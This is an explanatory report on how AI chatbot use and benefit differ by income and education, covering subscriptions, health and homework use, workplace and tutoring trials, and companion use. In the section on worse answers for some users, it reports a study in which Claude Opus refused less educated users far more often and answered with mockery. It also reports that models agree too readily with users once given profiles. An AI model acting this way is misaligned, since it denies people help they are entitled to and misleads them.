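Two people who both use ChatGPT may be using quite different versions of it. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* lists the options in spring 2026. ChatGPT's basic version was free but limited. For $8 a month a user could send more messages, for $20 she got faster service and early access to new features, and the top plan cost $100. Claude had a free version that could analyse text and images and write basic code, a $17 plan with more memory and higher limits, and a $100 plan. With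 more memory, a chatbot can use more of what the user has already told it, which matters more for a long project or a complicated illness than for a single question.

A $20 subscription comes to $240 a year. That is 0.8% of an income of $30,000 and 0.16% of an income of $150,000.

Few people of any class pay for AI systems. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) reports that about 3% of the bank's customer households do, with a median payment of $20 a month. CBS News cites an estimate of about 2% from PNC, another bank, and notes that 5% of households spend money on sports betting apps. Both banks found that well-off households were more likely to pay for AI.

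Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* gives the most detailed breakdown, using credit and debit card records. In early 2026, about 5% of cardholders with incomes of $150,000 or more paid for an AI service, compared with about 2.4% of those with incomes under $40,000. The gap between these groups grew from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in a year, but the share paying roughly doubled in every income group, so the top group remained a little over twice as likely to pay as the bottom group. Consumer Edge sells this kind of data, and its figures cover only people with cards.

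People get better versions of AI systems mainly through their employers, which figures on personal payments leave out. Ipsos found in April 2026 that a third of people who use AI for work have a service from their employer, while half rely on free versions or their own subscriptions. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work. Together these figures suggest that about one employed adult in eight has an AI service from an employer, several times the share of households that pay for one. Graduates use AI at work far more often, so employers' subscriptions probably widen the class gap more than personal ones do, and they often go to people who could most easily afford their own.

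Poorer users are more likely to have the free version, which has lower limits and, in some products, advertising. The limits may never matter to someone who asks a few questions a week, but they matter more to heavy users and to anyone who wants an AI agent to shop or negotiate for them against a company with a stronger agent.

### Health questions and homework

The gap between classes also depends on what people use AI for. For *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Pew Research Center surveyed adults in June 2026 about eight health-related uses, such as learning about a diagnosis. Among college graduates, 44% had used a chatbot for at least one of them, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less. By income, 48% of upper-income adults had done so, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults.

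Most of this gap exists because poorer people are less likely to use chatbots at all. Dividing each income group's health use by its chatbot use in February gives 68% for the lower-income group, 67% for the middle and 73% for the upper. Chatbot users are therefore about equally likely to ask about health whatever their income, though the comparison is approximate because chatbot use may have grown between February and June. A risk that comes with asking a chatbot about symptoms would affect a smaller share of lower-income adults than of upper-income adults, but nearly as large a share of lower-income chatbot users as of upper-income ones.

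The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Gottfried and colleagues asked in February whether people used chatbots "to get medical advice", 20% of adults said yes. With the eight questions in June, the figure was 34%. Some of that increase may be real, but people who look up a symptom or a drug may not think of it as getting medical advice.

Bassignana, Curry and Hovy surveyed 1,000 American and British adults and collected 6,482 of their prompts, according to Ford and Ford. People of higher socioeconomic status used chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, while those of lower status used them more for entertainment and general knowledge. Personal and emotional use, however, is roughly even across education levels.

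Schoolwork is the clearest case of heavier AI use in lower-income households. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each, in autumn 2025. Of teenagers in households with incomes under $30,000, 20% did all or most of their schoolwork with the help of chatbots. The share was 15% in households with incomes of $30,000 to $75,000, and 7% in those with higher incomes.

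This could hurt or help poorer teenagers. A boy who has a chatbot write his essays will learn less about writing, and Ford and Ford warn that such losses could add up over the years. A girl whose parents can't help with algebra or pay for a tutor may learn more by asking a chatbot to explain each step. Both would tell a pollster that they did most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Even the survey's questions about using chatbots to research a topic, solve a math problem or edit writing don't show whether the student or the chatbot did the thinking.

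Parents' attitudes don't seem to explain the gap. In both the poorest and richest households, 59% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting help with schoolwork from a chatbot. But supervision differed, as it did in Philadelphia's libraries. Only 43% of parents with incomes under $30,000 had ever talked to their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% of those with incomes of $75,000 or more.

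Race may account for some of the income gap. Among Black teenagers, 18% did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots, compared with 16% of Hispanic teenagers and 6% of white teenagers. McClain and colleagues report the figures for race and income separately, so we can't tell how much the two gaps overlap. Black and Hispanic teenagers were also more likely to say that chatbots had been very helpful for schoolwork, though students may find a chatbot helpful for finishing an assignment without learning from it.

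### People who don't use chatbots

Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots why not. The most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), followed by privacy (54%), distrust of the answers (45%) and not knowing how to use one (29%). Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start in the next year. Pew did not publish a breakdown of these reasons by income.

Lack of interest is hard to interpret, because people who report it may know exactly what a chatbot does and have no use for it, or may have only a vague idea of what it could do for them. People who have heard nothing at all about chatbots can hardly have chosen not to use them. In the same survey, 20% of lower-income adults were in this position, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. If none of them use a chatbot, they make up about a third of lower-income non-users and about an eighth of upper-income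 ones.

Ford and Ford found that 32% of non-users had opted out of AI, and that neither income nor education predicted which non-users had done so. Telling people more about AI may not lead them to use it. Ford and Ford cite a study of 100,000 Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which information about what AI could do changed workers' beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it. Employers' restrictions and the need for training were bigger obstacles, which suggests that part of the class gap comes from people's jobs rather than their attitudes.

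How much non-users lose depends on how much AI would have helped them. Bailey reports Census figures in which 53% of AI users with incomes above $150,000 felt that it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those with incomes under $25,000. If they are right, a typical poorer non-user has less to gain from starting than a typical richer one. Bailey also describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in which low-wage workers reported large gains, often because AI let them do things they couldn't do before. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran that survey, and very few poorer Americans use Claude. Those who do may be unusually skilled or motivated.

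Poorer people trust AI less, however, and this may protect some of them from bad advice because they never ask a chatbot for any. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation that runs a national survey panel, found that 35% of adults with incomes under $30,000 had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 58% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. People who used AI more also trusted it more, but the survey can't show which leads to the other.

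People who don't use chatbots can still encounter AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read AI-written answers without using a chatbot. Non-users can also lose out when an employer or competitor adopts AI, just as some Norwegian workers lost out when firms got broadband.

### Whether the gap is closing

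Like the gap in belief about the moon, the gap in AI use may be temporary. Repeated surveys are the best test. NORC asked about personal AI use three times in 2025:

| Education | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Some college | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 59% | 68% | 78% |
| Gap between top and bottom | 20 points | 17 points | 28 points |

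Use grew in every group, but the gap was eight points wider in November than in April. That change could easily be chance, because each poll had only about 1,100 to 1,250 people across the three groups. Graduates were about one and a half times as likely to use AI in both months. These figures give no sign that the gap was closing in 2025, and only weak evidence that it grew.

A larger Pew survey of workers, reported by The Spokesman-Review (2025), found a similar pattern. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the share using AI for at least some of their work rose from 13% to 16% among workers without a bachelor's degree and to 28% among those with one.

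Gaps in chatbot use can close quickly. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues found almost no difference. Pew changed its question between the surveys, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one, but this is unlikely to have affected men and women very differently. Men were still more likely to use chatbots every day (27%, compared with 20% of women). Class gaps could follow the same pattern. As the share of graduates who use AI nears 100%, other people will catch up if they keep adopting it, but differences in how often people use it, which version they have and what they do with it could last much longer.

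In October 2026, Epoch AI began a monthly survey that repeats the same core questions, which should make AI usage easier to track (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026). The wording differs from Epoch AI's March and July polls, so the October results aren't directly comparable with the spring income figures.

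## What people of different education get from AI answers

Two people can ask the same chatbot about the same problem and get different results. Education could affect how they describe the problem, how the chatbot answers, whether they notice anything wrong with the answer, and what they decide to do.

Someone asked a chatbot, "What is the best way to reduce my debt?" A common answer is to pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first. That is sensible for a person with two credit cards, but bad for one who is two months behind on her rent and could lose her home while she pays off a card. She will get better advice if she mentions the rent or the chatbot asks about it. Otherwise she has to know enough to see that the answer doesn't fit her situation.

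### Wording the question

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) collected the debt question for *The AI Gap* by asking people for the last ten requests they had sent to a chatbot. They also asked each person to choose a rung on a ten-rung ladder of social standing, and treated the bottom three as lower class and the top three as upper class. Where people place themselves may differ from their income or education.

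In a study by Bassignana and colleagues, lower-class participants wrote an average of 27 words per request, middle-class participants 22 and upper-class participants 18. Upper-class participants also chose slightly more abstract words. A simple program given only the words of a request could predict the writer's class better than chance, though not very accurately. Lower-class participants wrote words like "hello" and "thank you" more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

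These findings do not show that one class writes better requests, although a long request can include details, such as the rent, that a short one leaves out. Bassignana and colleagues did not test the answers people got. They also recruited through an online survey platform, whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than most people. Some participants may have had a chatbot invent their requests.

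The topics people asked about may matter more than their wording. Lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt or where in the US it was cheapest to live, while upper-class participants asked when to buy a house or how long to invest for. A wrong answer about debt might cost less than one about investing, but it is more likely to reach someone with no savings to absorb the loss.

### Worse answers for some users

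A chatbot may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models of the time, GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B, on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about school science or common misconceptions. The researchers put a short biography before each question and compared the models' answers with those they gave without a biography. Some biographies described a highly educated person and others someone with little schooling, and they also varied in whether the person was a native English speaker.

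On the misconception questions, all three models answered significantly fewer correctly when the biography described a less educated person. On the science questions, only Claude Opus was clearly worse for less educated users in general. Llama 3 was worse only for those who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small drop could be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for people who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

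Claude Opus also refused to answer these people almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. The other two models rarely refused anyone. When Claude refused less educated users, its wording was condescending or mocking 44% of the time. In one reply, it called the question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered such questions correctly for other users.

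These results probably exaggerate what real people experience. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were partly caricatures, and few people describe themselves to a chatbot before asking about science. But chatbots now store information about their users between conversations, so a model can have details of someone's schooling even if she doesn't mention it that day.

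Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest recent evidence is about user profiles in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before a question made all of them more likely to agree with the user when they shouldn't. The average increase was 7 percentage points, and it was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. The paper does not split its results by education, but people with more mistaken beliefs have more to lose from a chatbot that agrees with them.

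*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) examined class by having four models write maths and science explanations for students whose profiles included details such as income and college. All four wrote simpler explanations for low-income students than for high-income ones, and the largest gap, in GPT-4o, was 0.42 standard deviations. Simpler explanations may be better for students who are struggling, but a low income doesn't mean that a student is struggling. A bright student from a poor family could get easier material than she needs without knowing it.

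Models seem to respond much less to a user's class when nobody states it. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) found that models hardly picked up class cues from language alone. If that holds generally, users risk getting worse answers mostly because of what they have told the chatbot about themselves, not because of how they write.

### Noticing a problem with the answer

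People can copy an AI's answer without the knowledge they would need to check it. For *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), Yi, Xie and colleagues recruited 318 university students to study either game theory or the programming language Python. A randomly chosen two-thirds could use a GPT chatbot while they studied and did an assignment. All the students then took an exam without it.

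Yi and colleagues read the logs to see how students used the chatbot on the assignment. Students who copied its answers or ignored it did no better on the exam, on average, than those without a chatbot. Those who tried each problem before asking for help, questioned the chatbot's answers or corrected its mistakes scored higher.

Students from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge were more likely to work in this second way. In the Python course, students from middle- and high-ranked universities were 32 percentage points more likely to do so than students from low-ranked ones. University rank is only a rough stand-in for class, though family background affects who gets into the best universities.

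These habits accounted for about 30% of the link between background and exam scores in Python, and between 14% and 19% in game theory. Since students chose how to use the chatbot, the habits may partly reflect motivation or ability. Teaching every student to check answers might therefore raise scores by less than these figures suggest.

The chatbot got nearly all of the Python assignment right, so those students had almost no mistakes to correct. As models improve, the ability to spot a false statement will matter less. Better models won't necessarily help the woman who is behind on her rent, though. The advice she got was true in general but wrong for her, and a more accurate model could give her the same advice if it had no information about the rent.

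### Medical decisions

The clearest evidence that a good model doesn't guarantee good decisions comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of chatbots for self-diagnosis with 1,298 people in the UK. The models do well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but when members of the public used them, the answers were inaccurate and inconsistent. Bean and colleagues concluded that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

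Researchers who closely read 30 of the conversations found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes generated misleading or incorrect information themselves (Nature Asia, 2026). Benchmarks miss the first problem because an exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a man with chest pain has to realise that the ache in his left arm is worth mentioning. Simulated conversations also failed to predict these problems.

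The trial's main results are averages across all participants, so they don't show whether educated people get more from the model, as they may if they describe their symptoms better. Newer models that ask more follow-up questions might help everyone, especially people who don't know what to mention. But the trial does undermine the common argument that AI will help the poor most because a model that passes medical exams gives everyone a good doctor. The help people get depends on both the model and the person, so testing the model alone can't show how that help varies between classes.

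### When AI does the task

Trials that measure who gains most from AI seem to contradict one another, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the AI did. In some trials it did most of the task, in others it gave advice that people had to judge, and in others it did work that people were supposed to be practising.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early workplace trials, which mostly found that AI helped weaker workers more. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang with 444 professionals, ChatGPT helped people write better and faster, and those who had written worst without it gained more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. On average the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, but novice and less skilled agents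 resolved 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced gained little.

These trials compared people in the same kind of job, and Noy and Zhang's participants had all been to college. Hiring only graduates removes most of the class difference that AI might narrow or widen. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults with different levels of education. Some had finished high school but completed less than half of a college degree, and the others had gone further. Each person read an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, studied a report, and wrote a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

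| Share who found the root cause of the problem | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 50% | 84% | 35 points |
| More educated | 65% | 88% | 23 points |
| Gap | 15 points | 4 points | |

AI helped both more and less educated people, but it helped the less educated more. Less educated people with the assistant also did better than more educated people without it. The gap between the groups in the overall score for content and writing fell by about three-quarters, from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. Software graded the replies, but two students who marked a sample by hand, without knowing who had used AI, gave very similar scores.

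A small gap may have remained because the two groups used the assistant differently. In the chat logs, both wrote about the same amount to it and asked for help with the same share of the task. The more educated gave it more detailed instructions and were 7 percentage points more likely to start with a highly specific request. The less educated were 10 points more likely to paste its text straight into their reply.

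The conditions favoured a narrower gap. Everyone in the AI group got access to the assistant and a short tutorial, the assistant already had the report, and the report contained everything they needed to know about the business. A worker whose employer doesn't provide AI, or who has to work out which documents to give the assistant, might gain much less.

Unequal use could also outweigh the equalising effect. In the Census Bureau's figures, 46% of American workers who are graduates use AI to summarise information, compared with 16% of those with no college education. If Argentine workers used AI for tasks like this one just as unequally, and gained as much from it as people in the trial did, about 75% of the more educated and 55% of the less educated would find the root cause. That gap of 20 points would be wider than the 15 points without AI. This is only an illustration, since it mixes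 two countries and two definitions of education, but it shows how a tool that narrows a gap among its users can widen the gap in the population.

Better answers also don't necessarily lead to better pay. Cruces and colleagues did not measure wages and warn against using their results to predict them. If AI lets more people do a job well, employers might pay less for it, or they might hire people they used to turn away.

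### When AI gives advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, tested how AI advice affects business owners. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the study recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs with businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half got a business assistant powered by GPT-4 on WhatsApp, and the other half got written training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers then tracked revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

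On average, the AI assistant made no detectable difference. But businesses that were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, and those doing well may have done over 15% better. If a weak business earned $100 a month and a strong one $300, those changes would bring them to about $90 and $345, so the strong business would earn nearly four times as much as the weak one instead of three times.

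The abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* attributes the split to which advice owners chose and carried out. The wording of their questions and the content of the assistant's answers don't seem to explain it. Struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can raise costs or lower revenue without fixing the underlying problem. Successful owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their business.

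This is the most worrying result for poorer users because the weaker group lost money rather than just gaining less. However, the trial grouped people by business performance, not by education or family income. Owners of failing businesses may also have had less money to carry out the better suggestions or less time to think them over. David Holtz, one of the researchers, thinks users need some expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that human coaches might partly make up for a lack of it. He also thinks a somewhat different version of the programme would probably help the overwhelming majority of owners, though nobody has shown this yet.

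Most questions people ask about money and health resemble the Kenyan owners' questions more than the Argentine task. An answer about debt lists options, and the user has to choose one and carry it out. Income matters as well as education, because a person might know that she should move her debt to a cheaper loan and still be unable to get one.

### When AI replaces practice

The main purpose of schoolwork, unlike paid work, is to teach the person doing it. A student who hands in perfect algebra solutions hasn't got what she needed from the assignment if she can't do algebra afterwards.

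Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two AI chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost reports that the trial ran in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute maths sessions that covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints without giving the answer. A control group had only the usual materials, such as textbooks.

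AI improved students' work during practice. When the researchers took it away, students who had used GPT Base, a plain chatbot, got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The chatbot had done the part of the work they would have learned from. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

The 17% loss is an average over the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the effect differed by class. American teenagers from the poorest households are the most likely to do most of their schoolwork with chatbots. If they use chatbots the way the Turkish students used GPT Base, a similar loss per user would affect a larger share of them than of richer teenagers.

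Cruces and colleagues found less reason to worry about adults. After the business task, everyone answered questions about it without AI. Among less educated people, those who'd had the assistant scored slightly higher than those who hadn't, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among people who got a lot of help from the AI, time spent on the task seemed to matter a great deal. Those who took a long time scored 0.73 on these questions and those who rushed scored 0.07, although the two groups had done equally well on the task itself. Less educated people were no more likely than more educated people to rush while relying on AI (21% and 24%). The questions immediately followed the task and covered the same business, so they measured understanding of that problem and not a lasting skill.

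Tutoring programmes aim to let students practise with AI without copying its answers. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, evaluated an after-school English programme in Nigeria. Students aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers gave them an opening prompt that set the chatbot up as a tutor, and walked around to keep them on task.

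Students randomly chosen for the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Their English scores were 0.24 standard deviations higher. They also did better in the school's own exam, which covered the whole year's English.

Students from every background gained, but better-off students and those with higher prior grades gained more. De Simone and colleagues measured family background by factors such as internet access, a place to study and parents' education. They suggest that poorer students lost time getting used to computers, because for many the programme was one of their first chances to use one. If so, the gap might shrink in a longer programme. Poorer children in Philadelphia's libraries similarly lost computer time to learning the basics.

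This trial has two weaknesses. The control group got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from 18 hours of supervised English rather than from AI. Also, only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the control group took the final test. The average gain held up when the researchers checked for the effect of missing students, but those checks covered only the average. The difference between richer and poorer students could still be distorted if poorer students in one group were more likely to miss the test.

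Two trials from 2026 give no sign that AI tutors widen gaps. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested a tutor called Medly with students preparing for GCSE science, exams taken in England at about 16. Students who qualified for the Pupil Premium, extra government money that schools get mainly for students from low-income families, gained 0.28 standard deviations. The others gained 0.35, with no clear difference between the groups. But the confidence interval for that difference ran from −2.25 to 3.39 marks, so the trial could have missed a gap as large as the average benefit, which was between two and three marks depending on the subject.

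The other trial, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used software to choose each student's next Python problem. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from this, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The paper suggests that this may help close the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students, but a Python beginner may come from a rich family. Of these tutoring trials, only the Nigerian and English ones report results by family background.

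Software that picks the next problem makes a decision that beginners are least able to make well. The Nigerian students, by contrast, had to lead most of the conversation after the opening prompt. This difference could explain why weaker students gained most in the Python trial and stronger students gained most in the Nigerian one. But the trials also differed in subject, country and length, and the Python trial measured only the added benefit of choosing problems well.

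### Results that don't fit neatly

Sorting trials by what the AI does doesn't always explain who gains most, as studies of AI that writes code show. Cruces and colleagues describe three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more among the less experienced. In another study they describe, of more than 160,000 developers, the gains went mainly to experienced ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the experiments gave people access at random, while the larger study followed developers who took up AI on their own, and experienced developers may have chosen better uses for it. Another possible reason is that writing code is only part of the job, and experienced developers are better at deciding what to write and judging whether it works.

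Stronger students also gained more from AI in a university debating competition, according to the same review. Debaters can get arguments from a chatbot, but they have to choose among them and defend them against an opponent, so AI was perhaps closer to an adviser than a substitute.

As AI improves, it can also do more of the tasks it once only advised on. GPT-4 could tell a Kenyan shopkeeper to advertise. A more capable AI agent could look at her sales, write the advertisement, run it and stop if it lost money, leaving her fewer choices to make. That might help struggling owners most, as it did with the Argentine business task. But she would still need to give the agent accurate records, so an owner with no written accounts would be at a disadvantage however good the agent was. Cruces and colleagues note that the relative gains of more and less educated people could shift as models improve,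 which might weaken or reverse the narrowing of the gap they found.

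## Who turns to AI for company and emotional support

A common criticism of machine care is that the rich will be cared for by people and the poor by machines, because human care costs more. An hour with a therapist or carer takes an hour of paid time, while one more chatbot conversation costs the company that runs it very little. As chatbots get better at conversation, people with money can keep paying for a person, and everyone else will feel more pressure to settle for a chatbot. Keeping up friendships also takes evenings off and travel money, so poorer people may run short of company as well as care.

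This criticism claims that poorer people use AI for company and emotional support more than richer people do, and that they do so because they have no person to turn to, not because they prefer talking to a machine. American surveys support both claims better for children than for adults.

### Adults by education

In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,031 internet-using American adults for Elon University. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 27% were companion users, meaning they used chatbots at least occasionally and had used AI in the past six months to entertain themselves, share thoughts and experiences, get advice on personal matters, have company when lonely, discuss feelings, role-play or chat romantically.

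The share of companion users varied little with education, though it was slightly higher in the middle groups. It was 24% among people with a high school education or less, 31% among those with some college, 29% among those with a four-year degree and 25% among those with a postgraduate degree.

The definition of a companion user is very broad. Two-thirds of companion users had used AI to entertain themselves, so someone who asked a chatbot for a silly poem about her cat would count. Including such uses could hide a class gap in lonelier ones, but it doesn't seem to. The figures imply that about 27% of people were companion users, with or without a four-year degree. Multiplying this by the share of each group's companion users who turned to AI when lonely gives about 6% of all people without a degree and 5% of those with one. The same calculation for discussing feelings gives about 9% in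 both groups, close to the one adult in ten who uses a chatbot for emotional support in Pew's survey.

Companion-style use makes up a smaller part of graduates' AI use because they use AI far more for other things. In NORC's November 2025 poll, 50% of adults with a high school education or less used AI, compared with 78% of graduates. Dividing Elon's rates by these figures suggests that about half of the less educated AI users are companion users, compared with about a third of the graduates who use AI. This is a rough estimate because the two surveys were six months apart and defined AI use differently. If confiding in a chatbot carries a risk, it would affect about the same share of people at each level of education but a larger share of less educated AI users.

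Elon's survey left out adults who don't use the internet, who tend to be older and poorer. Including them would probably lower the rate in the least educated group most.

### Adults by income

Rainie and Husser give incomes for the 1,000 companion users but not for the other 3,031 people, so their tables don't show what share of each income group uses AI for company. Of the companion users who reported an income, 37% reported less than $50,000 and 27% reported $100,000 or more, compared with 24% and 50% of all adults in the Census figures that Epoch AI used as a baseline. If the two sources are comparable, adults in the poorer group would be nearly three times as likely to be companion users as those in the richer one.

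That estimate is probably far too high. Rainie and Husser weighted their sample to match the country on education, age, race, home ownership and other traits, but not on income. If YouGov's respondents were poorer than the average American, the companion users among them would be poorer too, even if income had no effect on companion-style use. A threefold gap by income would also be hard to reconcile with almost no gap by education.

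The tables do allow a comparison of richer and poorer companion users with each other, and of those with few and many close relationships.

| Companion users who | Income under $50,000 | Income $100,000 or more | 0–2 close relationships | 6 or more close relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots every day | 28% | 44% | 32% | 34% |
| Ask AI for advice on personal matters | 33% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
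| Discuss their feelings with AI | 34% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Turn to AI when lonely | 24% | 15% | 29% | 15% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 14% | 9% | 23% | 4% |

Among adults who use AI companions, richer users talk to chatbots more often and ask for more personal advice, while poorer users are more likely to turn to AI when they are lonely. The two groups discuss their feelings with AI about equally often. The richer users may have both human company and AI.

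Whether someone would rather talk with AI depends more on how many close relationships they have than on their income. The gap between 23% and 4% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 14% and 9% could easily be chance in groups of this size.

Poorer companion users also have fewer close relationships, which could explain why more of them prefer AI, if they really do. Among those with incomes under $50,000, 35% had two or fewer close relationships, compared with 14% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. AI was preferred by 23% of users with few close relationships, 10% of those with a moderate number and 4% of those with many. If income had no effect of its own, these rates and each income group's mix of relationships would predict that 13% of the poorer group and 9% of the richer group prefer AI. The actual figures were 14% and 9%, so differences in relationships could account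 for nearly the whole gap.

The same calculation explains less of the gap between the groups for loneliness. It predicts that 21.5% of the poorer group and 18.6% of the richer group would turn to AI when lonely, but the actual figures were 24% and 15%, so close relationships account for only about a third of the gap. Both calculations probably overstate the role of relationships. Many of the people with few close relationships are poorer, so anything else about being poor that draws them to AI gets counted as an effect of having few close relationships.

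Class may still matter. Being poor may be part of the reason someone has few friends, as when she works nights or can't afford to go out. Illness can cause both poverty and isolation. One companion user wrote, in answers that Elon University published, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions". Someone in that position may also have lost wages because of illness.

Most companion use takes place in ordinary chatbots. Of companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. Character.AI was about as common among poorer companion users (9%) as among richer ones (7%).

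### Teenagers and younger children

Teenagers' use of Character.AI differs by social class. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) used Pew's autumn 2025 survey of teenagers.

| Household income | Any chatbot | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 56% | 48% | 15% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 60% | 53% | 13% |
| $75,000 or more | 66% | 62% | 7% |

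Teenagers from poorer homes were less likely than those from richer homes to use ChatGPT, but about twice as likely to use Character.AI. Among teenagers who used any chatbot, about 27% of the poorest group used Character.AI, compared with 11% of the richest.

Pew did not ask teenagers what they used each app for, so a boy who fights dragons with an AI wizard and a girl who tells an AI boyfriend about her parents' divorce both count as users. Teenagers can also confide in ChatGPT, so the figures for individual apps don't show which group confides in AI more.

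Pew asked teenagers whether they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 12% said they had. McClain and colleagues report the results by race but not by income. The share was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among white teenagers.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives figures by income, and they show the clearest class gap in any of these surveys. The nonprofit, which rates media for families, surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It recruited them through parents on a panel that draws its members mostly at random from postal addresses.

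| Share of children who | Household income under $50,000 | $50,000 to $99,999 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (AI users only) | 49% | 35% | 28% |
| Have practised conversations or social skills with AI (AI users only) | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Would go to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems (all children) | 7% | 5% | 4% |

Children of all incomes were about equally likely to use AI, so differences in use don't explain why poorer children were more likely to discuss their feelings with it. If 86% of each group use AI, as in the whole sample, about 42% of all children in the poorest group have discussed their feelings with it, compared with 24% in the richest. Race doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. Among children who use AI, 37% of Black children and 35% of white children had discussed their feelings with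 it, though the share was higher for Hispanic children (45%).

Most of these conversations were probably occasional. Only 13% of children who use AI discussed their feelings with it at least once a week, while the overall figure of 37% includes children who had done so only once. This partly explains why the overall figure is so much higher than Pew's 12% of teenagers. A child who complains to a chatbot about her brother has discussed a personal problem, but she might not think of it as getting emotional support.

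Poorer children were much more likely to have discussed their feelings with AI, but hardly more likely to want to go to a chatbot first (bottom row of the table). More than half of the children in every income group would choose a trusted adult. So the gap probably reflects who is available to listen more than what children prefer. The data on loneliness are consistent with this. Among children who use AI, 45% of those who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of the others. However, Common Sense Media doesn't report whether the poorer children were lonelier.

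A later survey by the same organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), also suggests that liking chatbots isn't the main reason children use them. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 and 11% of teenage users enjoyed using them a lot. But that question covered chatbots in general, and a child can value a conversation about a problem without enjoying it.

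Evidence from other countries reveals little about class. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) compares the results by country, not by income group. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI.

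### What parents accept

The lowest-income parents are the most comfortable with their teenagers getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. McClain and colleagues found that 30% of parents with household incomes under $30,000 would be comfortable with this, compared with 16% of those in the middle income group and 18% of those with incomes of $75,000 or more. Overall, 58% of parents were against it.

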